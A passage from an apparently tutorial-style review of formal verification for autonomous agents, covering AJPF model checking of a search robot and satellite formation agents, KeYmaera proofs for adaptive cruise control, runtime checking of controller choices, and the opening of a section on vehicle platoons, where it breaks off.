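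The property □B¬bad avoids this, but AJPF cannot check it as written because B applies only to single facts. One has to introduce a positive fact such as "safe" and check □B safe instead. Under random percepts, this property fails for any robot that drops the belief when the sensor stops reporting "safe", but it would hold for a robot programmed to believe "safe" from the start and never revise that belief.

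Properties that connect a belief to a choice are more useful, and the ones that Dennis and colleagues verify for the two robots are mostly of this kind. The details still matter. Fisher and colleagues translated some of the British Rules of the Air into formulas for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft, and verified them with AJPF. Two of them are:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

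□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

An aircraft that cannot detect other aircraft satisfies the rule about approaching objects, because it never believes that one is approaching. The taxiing rule is harder to satisfy by accident, because an aircraft without a radio never learns that it has clearance and so satisfies the rule only if it never believes that it is taxiing. One could exclude that case by using the operator A to write the rule about the action of taxiing instead of the belief.

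A search robot with a dead sensor satisfies both the leaving rule and the coverage property. It drives to all nine squares, sees nobody, marks each one as empty and leaves. Like the taxiing rule, the leaving rule requires a positive belief before the robot may act. The weakness is in the program, which turns the absence of a sighting into the belief that a square is empty. A safer program would wait for an explicit "nobody here" reading. A robot with a dead sensor would then never leave, but the coverage property would need the assumption that the sensor eventually reports something. As with the careful lifter, an agent that relies more on evidence needs more assumptions before one can prove that it finishes its task.

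### The defence and later restatements

Fisher and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in their 2013 article in *Communications of the ACM*. They acknowledge that the search robot could miss a survivor under the rubble, but argue that the system would still not be incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

One of their reasons is the difference between accidental and knowing harm. They call a robot that was misled by wrong beliefs "innocent", but argue that few safeguards could protect people from a "vindictive" one. Fisher and colleagues express the requirement as a formula:

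B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I φ

The agent must never intend φ if it believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad. AJPF cannot check this directly either, because the belief contains an implication and a "◇". The programmer must supply a simple fact that stands for "φ is dangerous" and ensure that the agent derives it when it should. An agent that never considers consequences satisfies the requirement trivially.

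Fisher and colleagues also argue from how we judge people. They count a person's behaviour as safe if that person has considered all the information they have access to and competently made the safest decision they think possible. This is a reasonable standard for a decision, but it omits people's duty to look. We call a driver careless for pulling out without checking the mirror, even if the driver believed the road was clear. Similarly, a proof about what an agent does with its percepts does not establish that the agent gathers enough of them.

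Their argument that the method makes assumptions visible is stronger, and the rescue example supports it. The requirement that the person stay still is a separate term in the theorem, so any reader can object that injured people sometimes crawl. The conflict between the movement assumption and the program is also easy to find, because the assumption is only one line long. In a detailed simulation of the robot, both could be hidden in the code. But the method exposes only assumptions that someone has written down, and nothing in the properties checked by AJPF alone shows that they also hold for a robot with a dead sensor.

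Such a check does find faulty decision-making, often in situations the programmer did not consider. In a later keynote paper, Dennis gives the example of a robot with two plans, one to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and one to follow a path if it believes there is a path. The two percepts can occur in four combinations. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of them but follows the path instead of stopping when both percepts arrive together. Dennis describes such errors as typical of those the method detects.

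In *Assurance of Agent Systems* (2010), Winikoff asked how far existing research on formal verification helps assure us that an agent system will behave appropriately once deployed. In their 2023 textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher separate two tasks that this question combines. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, while validation checks that it meets people's real needs. By these definitions, the search robot with a dead sensor passes verification but fails validation. The book also extends the method beyond the agent, with chapters on verifying other components and on recognising when the world violates the model's assumptions.

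Fisher and colleagues also want to include probability in the properties they verify. The 2013 article proposes verifying that an agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. In the interview a year later, Fisher gave a more detailed example. When someone asks a robot something, there should be at least an 80% probability that it believes the request has been made and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. He told Muehlhauser that his group could verify either agents or probabilities at the time, and was still developing ways to combine the two.

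## Satellites in formation and the cost of considering every input

The search robot has a single percept, and Dennis and colleagues wrote its program to illustrate their method. Their second example is a larger program that steers satellites into formation, written for an engineering project and not originally with verification in mind. Checking this program against every possible input takes a lot of computation, and the shortcuts that reduce the computation also narrow what the proofs cover.

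The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, between about 250 and 2,000 km up. Each circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle most problems itself. It has thrusters on three axes, x, y and z, with two fuel lines for each. It must fly to an assigned place in a formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptures.

### Four engines

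The software on each satellite has four parts, which Dennis and colleagues call engines:

- The physical engine is the feedback controller, which reads the sensors and fires the thrusters in real time.
- The continuous engine does longer calculations, such as working out a path to a new position.
- The reasoning engine is the BDI agent.
- The abstraction engine sits between the agent and the other two engines and carries all traffic between them.

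The abstraction engine turns numbers into "shared beliefs", which the agent receives as percepts. For each thruster, the engine gets the pressure in both incoming fuel lines and in the outgoing one, along with a current and a voltage. If the outgoing pressure falls below 1, it adds the shared belief broken(x), and removes it when the pressure recovers. For position, it calls a function that checks whether the satellite's coordinates are close enough to its destination, then adds or removes a belief such as close_to(middle).

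The abstraction engine also translates the agent's orders into function calls. When the agent orders a fuel line change for thruster x, the engine sets three valves, records that x now uses line 2, waits, and removes broken(x). If the pressure is still low, the next batch of sensor data brings broken(x) back.

### Reading the percepts off the code

Apart from messages, everything the agent learns about the outside world comes through the abstraction engine, and every change to a shared belief is an explicit instruction in that engine's code. Dennis and colleagues could therefore find the possible percepts by looking for those instructions. There are four kinds:

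- close_to(p): the satellite is close to position p;
- broken(t): thruster t is broken;
- thruster_bank_line(t, b, l): thruster t is in bank b and uses fuel line l;
- get_close_to(p, plan): "plan" is the name of a plan for reaching p.

The hardware and the formations fix most of the values. There are three thrusters, two fuel lines and eight values for a position: left, middle, right, the four corners of a square, and "none" for a satellite that the formation does not need. The plan's name could be anything, because the continuous engine computes it. But the agent passes the name on without examining it, so the single placeholder "plan" can stand for every name without losing any behaviour.

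The environment model then replaces the other three engines and adds or removes these beliefs at random.

If n percepts can each be present or absent, the environment has 2ⁿ possible inputs each time it draws a new set. Leaving the banks aside, the list above contains 8 + 3 + 6 + 8 = 25 percepts, and 2²⁵ is about 34 million. Over k draws, there are 2ⁿᵏ possible input histories. Five draws give 1,024 histories with two percepts and about 1.1 trillion with eight. AJPF does not have to follow each history separately, because many lead to the same state, which it explores only once. Still, Dennis and colleagues found the full list too large for most of their experiments and supplied only a selection of percepts for each proof.

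### Proofs about one satellite

In the simplest case, nothing breaks and the agent's goal is to take the middle position in a line. The agent requests a plan, waits to receive it, orders the satellite to carry it out, and waits for close_to(middle). It then records that it is in position, orders the satellite to run the routine that holds it there, and adds the belief maintaining(middle).

A random environment may withhold the plan or the arrival report forever, so the proof needs two assumptions. Slightly simplified, they are:

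- Planning succeeds: □(A ask_for_plan → ◇B have_plan)
- Plan execution succeeds: □(A execute_plan → ◇B in_position)

AJPF verified that if both assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes that it is maintaining the middle position (◇B maintaining(middle)). The assumptions are part of the formula that AJPF checks, so a run that violates either one satisfies the formula automatically. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues instead used a theorem prover to combine their assumptions with AJPF's results afterwards. AJPF also verified a version without the first assumption: if plan execution succeeds, the agent either eventually believes that it is maintaining its position or never believes that it has a plan.

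Two more assumptions deal with a broken thruster:

- Changing line succeeds: □(A change_line(x) → ◇¬B broken(x))
- No irreparable breaks: □(B broken(x) → □¬B aborted)

With all four assumptions, AJPF verified that the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position, provided that only thruster x can break. Adding the corresponding assumptions for y and z made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. When any of the three thrusters may break, Dennis and colleagues therefore give a weaker result, which rests only on the first two assumptions:

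◇(B maintaining(middle) ∨ B broken(x) ∨ B broken(y) ∨ B broken(z))

(The printed formula has no brackets after ◇, but without them it would ask whether a thruster is broken at the very start.)

They ran these checks on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The preprint and the journal article give slightly different figures:

| What AJPF verified | Percepts supplied | Preprint | Journal article |
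|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its position; nothing breaks | 2 | 33 states, 10 s | 33 states, 12 s |
| Reaches its position; only x may break | 4 | 2,890 states, 7 min 19 s | 2,754 states, 9 min 4 s |
| Reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken; any may break | 8 | 16,609 states, 1 h 18 min 42 s | the same |

The number of possible inputs per draw rises from 4 to 16 to 256. Each state pairs a program state with a state of an automaton built from the formula, and the formulas differ, so the state counts do not isolate the effect of having more inputs.

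The most computationally demanding of these proofs shows little about repairs. A run satisfies the weaker property as soon as the agent believes that a thruster is broken, whatever the agent does next, so an agent with no plan for switching fuel lines could still satisfy it. However, the proof shows that if planning and plan execution succeed, only a reported thruster fault can keep the agent from finishing.

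The result for thruster x requires the agent to recover, but its fourth assumption, "no irreparable breaks", depends on one of the agent's own decisions. The agent itself adds the belief "aborted" when it gives up. If a programming error made it give up at the first break, while the second fuel line was still good, every such run would violate the assumption, so AJPF would not report the error. An assumption only about the world, such as that x never fails while it is on its second line, would allow AJPF to check the decision to abort.

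The first two assumptions have a milder form of the same problem. The agent itself adds "have_plan" and "in_position" after the relevant percept arrives, so a program that failed to add them would violate the assumptions instead of the theorem. The assumptions could avoid this by stating that the plan and the arrival report eventually come, using the operator P, which refers to percepts directly.

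### A leader and four followers

In the larger scenario, a fifth agent, the leader, assigns four satellites to places in a line or a square. It is pure software, with no sensors or abstraction engine. Its inputs are messages, which Dennis and colleagues identified from the "send" instructions in the satellites' programs. In the reported runs, the environment can deliver four messages, each stating that one of the satellites is maintaining its position.

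The proofs about the leader assume that once it believes it has told any satellite its place, it eventually believes that the satellite has reported being there. AJPF verified that the leader eventually believes the line is complete (1,381 states, 18 min 6 s) and that it never believes it has given the left place to two satellites (2,751 states, 26 min 47 s). Another result, which took about as long, is meant to show that the leader never gives one satellite two places, but the formula as printed rules out only giving it all three places (left, middle and right) at once.

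A change of formation takes longer to verify. AJPF took 29 min 58 s and 1,892 states to verify that the leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a square. It took 1 h 5 min 21 s and 3,333 states to verify that whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line.

Dennis and colleagues checked a follower separately. If planning and plan execution succeed, a follower assigned to the middle of a line eventually believes it has reported to the leader (602 states, 5 min 33 s). It sends that report only if it believes it is maintaining its assigned position (602 states, 4 min 41 s).

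These results do not fully support the two theorems about changing formation. Both theorems assume that every satellite responds when given a place, in the square for the first and in the line for the second, but the follower's proofs cover only the middle of a line. In those proofs, the environment can send the order to drop the line but never a message that assigns a place. A follower that already has a place ignores any new one until it has dropped the old formation, so it would stay where it was if the order to drop were lost. The reported follower runs do not include this case because no new place ever arrives.

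### Why each run takes so long

The number of inputs explains only part of the running time. Even the smallest satellite proof took 12 seconds for 33 states, or about a third of a second per state. AJPF is slow because it runs the real program through several layers. Java Pathfinder's virtual machine, itself a Java program, executes the Gwendolen interpreter, which executes the agent, so a single transition in the model can require executing a great deal of Java bytecode.

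Agents that derive many beliefs by rule take even longer to verify. When Dennis and colleagues enlarged the search robot's grid from three-by-three to six-by-six, the number of states for the leaving rule rose 3.6-fold, from 52 to 187, but the running time rose 27-fold, from 31 seconds to 14 min 6 s. They attribute the slowdown to Gwendolen's inefficient evaluation of rules such as "the area is empty if every square is empty". The satellites' leader also relies on such rules, and its proofs about changing formation took about one second per state.

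The formula also adds to the computation. AJPF translates the property into an automaton and explores it in step with the program, and each extra assumption makes that automaton larger. Dennis and colleagues report this obstacle for the full repair theorem with three thrusters.

### Faults that testing had missed

Before verifying the agent, the team tested the whole system in simulation and in a hardware test facility. In simulation, an agent called a "gremlin" broke components at specified points. In the test facility, people pushed the satellites off course by hand.

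Model checking still exposed situations that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the agent has already aborted its manoeuvre when it learns that a thruster has just broken. In another, the agent receives a report that a thruster it had fixed is broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases, and in the final program the agent aborts if a repaired thruster breaks a second time.

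Both faults depend on the order in which information arrives. The gremlin could produce only the orders that someone had thought to specify, while the random environment also produced others. The second case is also quite realistic, because a failed repair produces exactly the sequence that the original program could not handle. After a change of fuel line, the abstraction engine removes broken(x) without first checking the pressure, and the next low reading adds it again.

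### Restrictions that break the over-approximation

The transfer theorem requires a coarse model to match every step of the real system. The satellite models cannot always do this, because Dennis and colleagues restricted them to save time. A fault found in a restricted model can still be real, but a proof covers only the inputs that the model supplies.

The most visible restriction is that the proofs cover only some percepts. The recovery proof assumes that the y and z thrusters never fail, so it leaves out simultaneous failures and cases where a second thruster breaks while the agent is repairing the first. The satellite proofs also use only the middle position. The agent's plans treat most positions alike, so a similar proof should work for "left", but "none" has its own plan and would need a separate check.

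The environment also never reports that a thruster is on its second fuel line, but this omission is harmless. The agent's only rule about fuel lines checks whether the thruster is on the first, so the agent treats a thruster on the second line like one with no line reported.

The timing of percepts is a less obvious restriction. Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent acts. A real thruster could break after the agent has chosen a plan but before it gives the order, so that the agent acts on outdated information, but the model includes no such run. Leaving out such runs is reasonable if the agent decides in milliseconds and the thruster data change slowly, but this assumes that the computer is fast enough.

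Percepts can also change while the agent waits, as it may while a satellite flies to its position. If a thruster breaks mid-flight, the model can only represent it as breaking when the agent gives the order to fly. The agent often cannot tell the difference, but the model has no run in which a thruster breaks and recovers between two actions, or first breaks after the agent has taken its last action and finished updating its beliefs. An engineer could include these cases by letting the environment draw new percepts at every reasoning step, but each draw could add as many as 2ⁿ branches.

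These timing restrictions also weaken the claim that the method makes assumptions explicit. The theorem includes "planning succeeds", and the published results list the percepts supplied for each proof, but neither includes the rule that percepts change only when the agent acts. That rule is in the environment model's code, which is where Dennis and colleagues say the assumptions of detailed models are hidden.

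Message corruption, unknown agents and malicious agents are explicitly excluded. The random environment still covers some false messages, because it can send the leader a report that the third satellite is in position when that satellite is far from it. It therefore includes corrupted messages that happen to form valid reports, but not messages with an unknown name or an impossible position.

They also left thruster failures out of the runs with several agents, so the leader never receives a message that a satellite has aborted. Its program can respond to such a message by changing the formation from a square to a line if possible. AJPF therefore verified the planned change of formation but not the change in response to a failure, and responding to failures is one of the main reasons to give the leader any autonomy.

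We can still use a restricted proof by stating the restriction as an assumption of the theorem: if only thruster x breaks, and percepts change only when the agent acts, then the agent recovers. Someone must justify these assumptions for the real satellite or monitor whether they hold in flight.

### Exporting the agent's model to other checkers

In their conclusions, Dennis and colleagues call the slowness of agent verification their most urgent problem. One response is to run the program once and reuse the result. As AJPF explores a program, it builds a compact graph of numbered states and the transitions between them. The graph also records which of the property's basic facts, such as "the leader believes it has informed satellite 1", are true in each state.

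Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), export this graph to two other model checkers. One is SPIN, which Bell Laboratories first developed in the 1980s and which compiles each check into a fast C program. They tested it on the satellites' leader with six properties of increasing length, on a 2.8 GHz Core i7 MacBook with 8 GB of memory:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF and SPIN together | SPIN's share |
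|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, exporting saves almost nothing, because AJPF still has to run the program to build the graph. The sixth property is an exception, since AJPF alone ran out of stack space while building the formula's automaton, but SPIN could handle the formula. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013), an earlier version of the work, claimed that exporting improves efficiency, but the later paper calls such gains unclear for individual runs.

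The benefit comes from checking several properties on one graph. The graph for the sixth property took about 22 minutes to build and records all the facts needed for the other five. From the published times, checking all six in SPIN would take roughly 23 minutes, whereas AJPF alone took over 80 minutes for the first five. A property that mentions a new fact would require a new graph. AJPF also can no longer stop exploring a run once that run has satisfied the property, and certifiers would have to assess two tools instead of one.

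The other target is PRISM, which calculates probabilities, so Dennis and colleagues added a way to attach a probability to each random choice in the environment. They tried it on an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects a potential collision 90% of the time. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades whenever a collision threatens. They had put that figure into the model, so the result mainly confirms that the translation works. For versions of the aircraft program with 42 to 408 states, AJPF took 3 to 19 seconds to build the graph and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check it.

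Adding probabilities to the environment model makes it possible to calculate how often a satellite will fail to reach its position, which the random environment cannot show. But the model then no longer just allows everything, and the result depends on the chosen probabilities. If a sensor worked only 80% of the time, the figure of 0.9 would be invalid, but a proof that covered both a working and a failing sensor would still hold.

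AJPF is still available in *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), a University of Manchester software release that also includes the agent languages Gwendolen and GOAL and a Gwendolen variant for hybrid autonomous systems. In 2026, researchers still recommended AJPF for checking robots' executive decisions. AJPF depends on Java Pathfinder, and Khawaja's *Google Summer of Code 2025 Final Work Product* (2025) describes five months of work that extended Java Pathfinder's support for features of Java 11 and 17. Those changes let it analyse more modern Java programs, but they do not reduce the number of input combinations that an agent's environment can produce.

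## Adaptive cruise control proved safe in two parts

Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the search robot's movements succeed to conclude that it really finds anyone. For their third example, adaptive cruise control, they could build on an existing proof about movement. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car ahead. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars never collide if they all follow a certain rule about distance. Dennis and colleagues then wrote an agent to drive such a car and used AJPF to check that it follows the part of the rule that restricts acceleration.

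### Two cars as a hybrid program

For two cars, Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Its user guides a logical proof instead of computing reachable values. The constants can remain symbols in the proof, so one proof covers every braking strength and reaction time. However, Dennis and colleagues point out that such proofs generally take a long time and require highly skilled users.

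KeYmaera works on hybrid programs, which mix ordinary program steps with differential equations:

- x := θ gives x the value θ, and x := ∗ gives it any value at all;
- ?H continues if H is true and otherwise discards the run;
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α∗ repeats α any number of times;
- x′ = θ & H lets x change at rate θ for any length of time, as long as H stays true.

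The model has a leader l and a follower f on a straight lane, each with a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. No car can accelerate faster than A or brake harder than B. In an emergency, every car can brake at b or harder, where b ≤ B, and ε is the longest time a car may take to react. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

```
llc      ≡  (leader; follower; motion)∗

leader   ≡  a_l := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A)

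follower ≡  (a_f := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ −b))
          ∪ (?Safe; a_f := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ A))
          ∪ (?(v_f = 0); a_f := 0)

motion   ≡  t := 0;
            t′ = 1, and for each car x′ = v, v′ = a
            & t ≤ ε, and for each car v ≥ 0
```

In each round, both cars choose an acceleration and then move. The leader may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes can deliver, regardless of the follower. The follower may always brake at b or harder, but it may choose freely only if the condition Safe holds. If Safe does not hold, a moving follower must brake.

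The last line of "follower" lets a stopped car stay where it is. Without it, a stopped car that was too close could only brake. Its speed cannot fall below zero, so time could not advance, and the model would be stuck like the heater with a missing switch.

The equations in "motion" are the usual ones for position, speed and acceleration. The clock t forces a new decision within time ε.

### The safe distance

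The condition Safe comes from the worst case. Suppose that the follower starts to accelerate at A just as the leader brakes at B, and that the follower does not notice for the full time ε. By then it has travelled

εv_f + Aε²/2

and its speed is v_f + Aε. If it then brakes at b, it needs a further distance of

(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f).

The leader stops after v_l²/(2B). Adding up the follower's two distances, we find that it stops behind the leader if

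x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

This is the condition Safe. It treats the cars as points, but adding a car's length to x_f corrects for that.

The preprint by Dennis and colleagues prints the condition without the term εv_f, the distance the follower covers at its original speed before it reacts. Loos and colleagues include the term in both their conference paper and their technical report, and the derivation shows that it belongs there. It makes a large difference at motorway speeds. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. The required gap is

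90 − 56.25 + 1.4 × (0.25 + 15) ≈ 55.1 m

with the term, and only 34.1 m without it. A follower 35 m behind would pass the shorter test. If it accelerated for half a second while the leader braked as hard as possible, it would hit the stationary leader at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

### Why the cars never collide

The proof uses a relation f ≪ l, "f is safely behind l". It holds when f is behind l, neither car is reversing, and

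x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The left side is the point where the follower would stop if it braked at b from now on, and the right side is where the leader would stop if it braked at B. In differential dynamic logic, the logic KeYmaera uses, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α. The theorem is

(f ≪ l) → [llc](f ≪ l).

If the follower starts safely behind the leader, it is safely behind at the end of every run. A run may end at any point of the drive, so the follower stays safely behind throughout.

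The leader's stopping point never moves backwards, because it changes at the rate v_l(1 + a_l/B) and a_l is at least −B. The follower's changes at the rate v_f(1 + a_f/b), so it never moves forwards while the follower brakes at b or harder. If the follower does anything else, Safe already guarantees enough room for it to accelerate fully for the time ε. The follower's stopping point therefore stays behind the leader's.

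The cars therefore cannot touch. If they did, the follower would be at least as fast as the leader at the moment of contact. Since b ≤ B, its stopping point would then be level with the leader's or beyond it, which we have just ruled out.

KeYmaera's proof splits into fifteen cases, depending on whether each car brakes, coasts or accelerates and on which option the follower uses. In the hardest case, the leader brakes while the follower accelerates. Loos and colleagues had to supply an intermediate inequality for it, essentially Safe with the elapsed time t in place of ε. KeYmaera then completed the case with only a little help in simplifying the arithmetic.

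### From one lane to a highway

Loos and colleagues extend the result to any number of cars and lanes without analysing the motion again. If every car is safely behind the one directly ahead, each is also safely behind all the cars further ahead, so reaction delays along a queue don't add up to a crash. They represent a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another. The car may appear only where it is safely behind its new leader and its new follower is safely behind it. During a gradual change, the car exists in both lanes. According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, researchers have also carried out the many-car proofs in KeYmaeraD, a prover built for distributed hybrid systems.

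The theorem applies to straight lanes, and it assumes that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly and that every car receives accurate data within ε. The program's structure also builds in the assumption that all the cars choose their accelerations at the same moments, which lets the car behind react as soon as another car merges in front of it. In the example above, the program would let a car cut in 35 m ahead of another at the same speed. If the car behind were accelerating and noticed only half a second later, a hard stop by the merging car would lead to the same 51 km/h crash. An engineer could prevent this by requiring the longer distance in Safe for the car behind as well. Loos and colleagues list asynchronous sensors, inaccurate sensors and curved lanes among the problems for future work.

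### An agent with goals and traffic rules

The hybrid program gives the follower no reason to go anywhere. A car that brakes to a halt and never moves again satisfies it perfectly. The agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote in Gwendolen has a goal, to drive at the speed limit. It receives four percepts: "safe", "at speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". Its main plans are:

- If it is below the speed limit and believes "safe", and the driver is touching neither pedal, it accelerates. Otherwise it waits until it can.
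- If it reaches the speed limit under the same conditions, it holds its speed.
- If it loses the belief "safe" and the driver is not braking, it brakes.
- If the driver brakes, it brakes.
- If the driver accelerates, it accelerates, provided that it believes "safe" and the driver is not also braking.

AJPF explored the agent with all combinations of the four percepts and verified that

□(A accelerate → B safe).

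Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is at a safe distance.

A second agent changes lanes according to the British Highway Code. It drives in the leftmost lane unless it wants to overtake, which it does on the right. It has seven percepts, such as "safe left", "car ahead in lane" and "changed lane". The abstraction engine reports a car ahead once it is less than 200 yards away, which should happen before the agent needs to slow down for it. Dennis and colleagues did not rely on this order of events, however, and let the percepts arrive in any order. They verified that

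□(A change_right → B safe_right) ∧ □(A change_left → B safe_left).

The agent changes lane only if it believes the change in that direction is safe. Its printed program has no plans for speed, so the two results concern separate programs. A real car would need both sets of plans at once.

### Where the two proofs meet

The argument for two cars in one lane has three steps:

1. If the agent accelerates, it believes "safe" (verified by AJPF).
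2. If the agent believes "safe", the condition Safe is true of the actual cars (assumed).
3. If every choice the follower makes is one that the hybrid program permits, the cars never collide (proved in KeYmaera).

Dennis and colleagues say they aim to show that goals and traffic rules do not stop the agent from obeying the safety constraints. They explicitly assume that "safe" is calculated correctly. In their tests, a simulated environment written in Java calculated it and passed the result to the abstraction engine.

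The missing term shows why this assumption matters. AJPF supplies "safe" at random, regardless of distance, so its result would be the same with either formula. With the shorter formula, the agent would still accelerate only when it believed "safe", but the car could crash. In a milder example, the abstraction engine's code adds "at speed limit" only once the speed has exceeded the limit. The agent then holds that speed, so the car settles slightly above the limit.

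The percept must also arrive in time. The car acts on one set of measurements until the orders based on the next set take effect, and ε has to cover this period. If the sensors measure every 0.3 seconds, and processing, reasoning and actuation take another 0.2, then ε is 0.5. An extra 0.1 seconds of reasoning would increase the required gap in the example from 55.1 to 59.5 m. AJPF does not measure reasoning time, and the KeYmaera proof takes ε as given, so someone has to establish a bound on ε separately.

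*Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, by Loos, Witmer and colleagues, studies cars that receive updates by radio. A longer ε makes an update more likely to arrive, but it lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

The third step requires more than AJPF verified. The hybrid program forces a moving car that fails Safe to brake at b or harder, but the verified property restricts only acceleration. An agent that never braked could satisfy it. The actual agent does have a plan to brake when it loses "safe", so one might also check

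□(¬B safe → ◇(A brake ∨ B safe)).

This still sets no deadline or braking force. The action "brake" is as coarse as the percepts. When the driver is pressing the pedal, the abstraction engine applies the driver's braking value. Otherwise, the simulation picks a random one.

A light touch on the brake pedal could therefore make the car behave in a way the hybrid program does not include. If "safe" disappears while the driver is braking at 1 m/s², the agent's plan for losing "safe" does not apply, because the driver is already braking. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 450 m to stop. None of the printed plans starts the brakes if the driver releases the pedal while the car is still too close. AJPF would not report a violation in either case, because the agent is not accelerating.

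*Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) divides control differently. In one of its examples, a driver may accelerate freely while a safety constraint proved in KeYmaera holds, and the controller takes over as soon as the constraint stops holding.

For lane changes, "safe left" and "safe right" have to cover the car behind in the new lane as well as the one ahead. While the car changing lanes is in both lanes, it also has to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead in both.

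### Each proof simplifies the other half

KeYmaera's model over-approximates the decision-maker by letting the follower arbitrarily choose any permitted acceleration, while AJPF's model over-approximates the world by letting "safe" disappear and return even if no car has moved. The real system combines one particular decision-maker with one particular world, so both proofs apply to it if both over-approximations are sound.

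This division suits the strengths of the two tools. Unlike linear hybrid automata, hybrid programs can express complex logical conditions, but Dennis and colleagues consider the language too low-level for programming complex decisions conveniently. AJPF, in turn, cannot solve differential equations. However, each model can produce false alarms that the other would rule out. Neither model can be used to prove that the car ever reaches the speed limit, because the follower in the hybrid program may stay stopped forever and the agent's environment may never supply "safe".

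In 4 of the 16 combinations of the first agent's percepts, the driver brakes and accelerates at once. The agent then brakes, because its plan for accelerating requires that the driver is not braking. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could transmit this contradiction, and they leave open whether including it is really an over-approximation. A driver can also press both pedals at once, without any fault. Had AJPF found a violation in these combinations, an engineer who assumed that drivers never do this might have wrongly dismissed it as a false alarm. The case for keeping the input is strong, since excluding it would remove only a quarter of the combinations.

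A proof that covers a free choice is also useful in systems without an agent. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* starts from an abstract model that covers a class of safe designs, then shows that a more specific controller refines it, meaning the controller does only what the abstract model permits. Engineers can then improve fuel economy or comfort within those limits, and the safety proof still holds.

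*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applied KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, to several designs of a decision module for driving within a lane. The proofs revealed which assumptions safety required, and the researchers used these to refine the requirements and define the conditions under which the driving feature may operate. This weakens the objection that detailed models hide their assumptions. In a hybrid program, the limits on braking and reaction time are named constants that any reader can question. Assumptions in the program's structure, such as that all cars react at the same moments, are still easy to miss.

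### Checking each decision on the road

The agent proof and the hybrid proof meet at a percept and a few named actions. Another method is to compare the actual numbers. ModelPlex, a technique available for KeYmaera X proofs, turns the permitted choices in a hybrid program into a formula that a computer can evaluate while the car is driving. For the follower, writing a_f⁺ for the acceleration that the controller has just chosen, the core of the formula would be

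(−B ≤ a_f⁺ ≤ −b) ∨ (Safe ∧ −B ≤ a_f⁺ ≤ A) ∨ (v_f = 0 ∧ a_f⁺ = 0).

This check would catch the driver's light braking, because Safe is false and −1 is not between −8 and −5. It does not depend on how the controller works, so it applies to both a BDI agent and a neural network. It does require accurate measurements of both cars.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this approach to neural networks that control a car on a single lane, with another car ahead or behind. It proves in KeYmaera X that a set of permitted control choices avoids collisions however long the trip lasts. The other car may change its acceleration at any time, and the controlled car may take up to T seconds to respond, so the model no longer assumes that both cars react together. The controlled car's reaction time and braking power may also vary within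 bounds during the drive.

Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting formula. A monitor can check each action the network chooses and replace an unsafe one with a fallback controller's action. Such networks often assign a probability to each possible action, so a shield can use more of what the network has learned by selecting the most probable action that passes the check. Finally, a verifier can prove before deployment that the network's actions pass the check in every state that satisfies the hybrid proof's invariant, in which case no monitor is needed.

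Verification before deployment is closest to what Dennis and colleagues did with AJPF, since both check the decision-maker against a condition taken from a hybrid proof. But the network's verifier works with positions and speeds, and considers only states that the invariant allows, so it can directly check how the network handles distances. The AJPF result depended on "safe" being correct. Verifying the network takes a lot of computation, and standard verifiers for neural networks do not support the nonlinear conditions that realistic models produce, so the group uses its own tool, NCubeV.

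The study characterised all the unsafe behaviour of two networks trained in a highway simulator supplied with the case study. It also found inconsistencies between the simulator and the written specification that the formal model was based on. Prebet and colleagues tried to fix these but still found many counterexamples, which they regard as a sign of problems in the training environment. They call the mismatch a "model-to-simulation gap". A network can learn to drive well in a simulator and still be unsafe if the simulator does not match the model's assumptions about the real world.

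## Vehicle platoons and the timing that coarse models leave out

The cruise control proof needed a bound on the car's reaction time, which AJPF could not supply. Deadlines matter even more when vehicles have to cooperate. In a platoon, several vehicles follow each other closely along a motorway, which can reduce congestion and fuel consumption. A professional drives the first vehicle, and software controls the speed and steering of the rest. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote a Gwendolen agent that handles joining and leaving. They checked its decisions with AJPF and the platoon's deadlines with a second model checker, UPPAAL.

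### Joining a moving platoon

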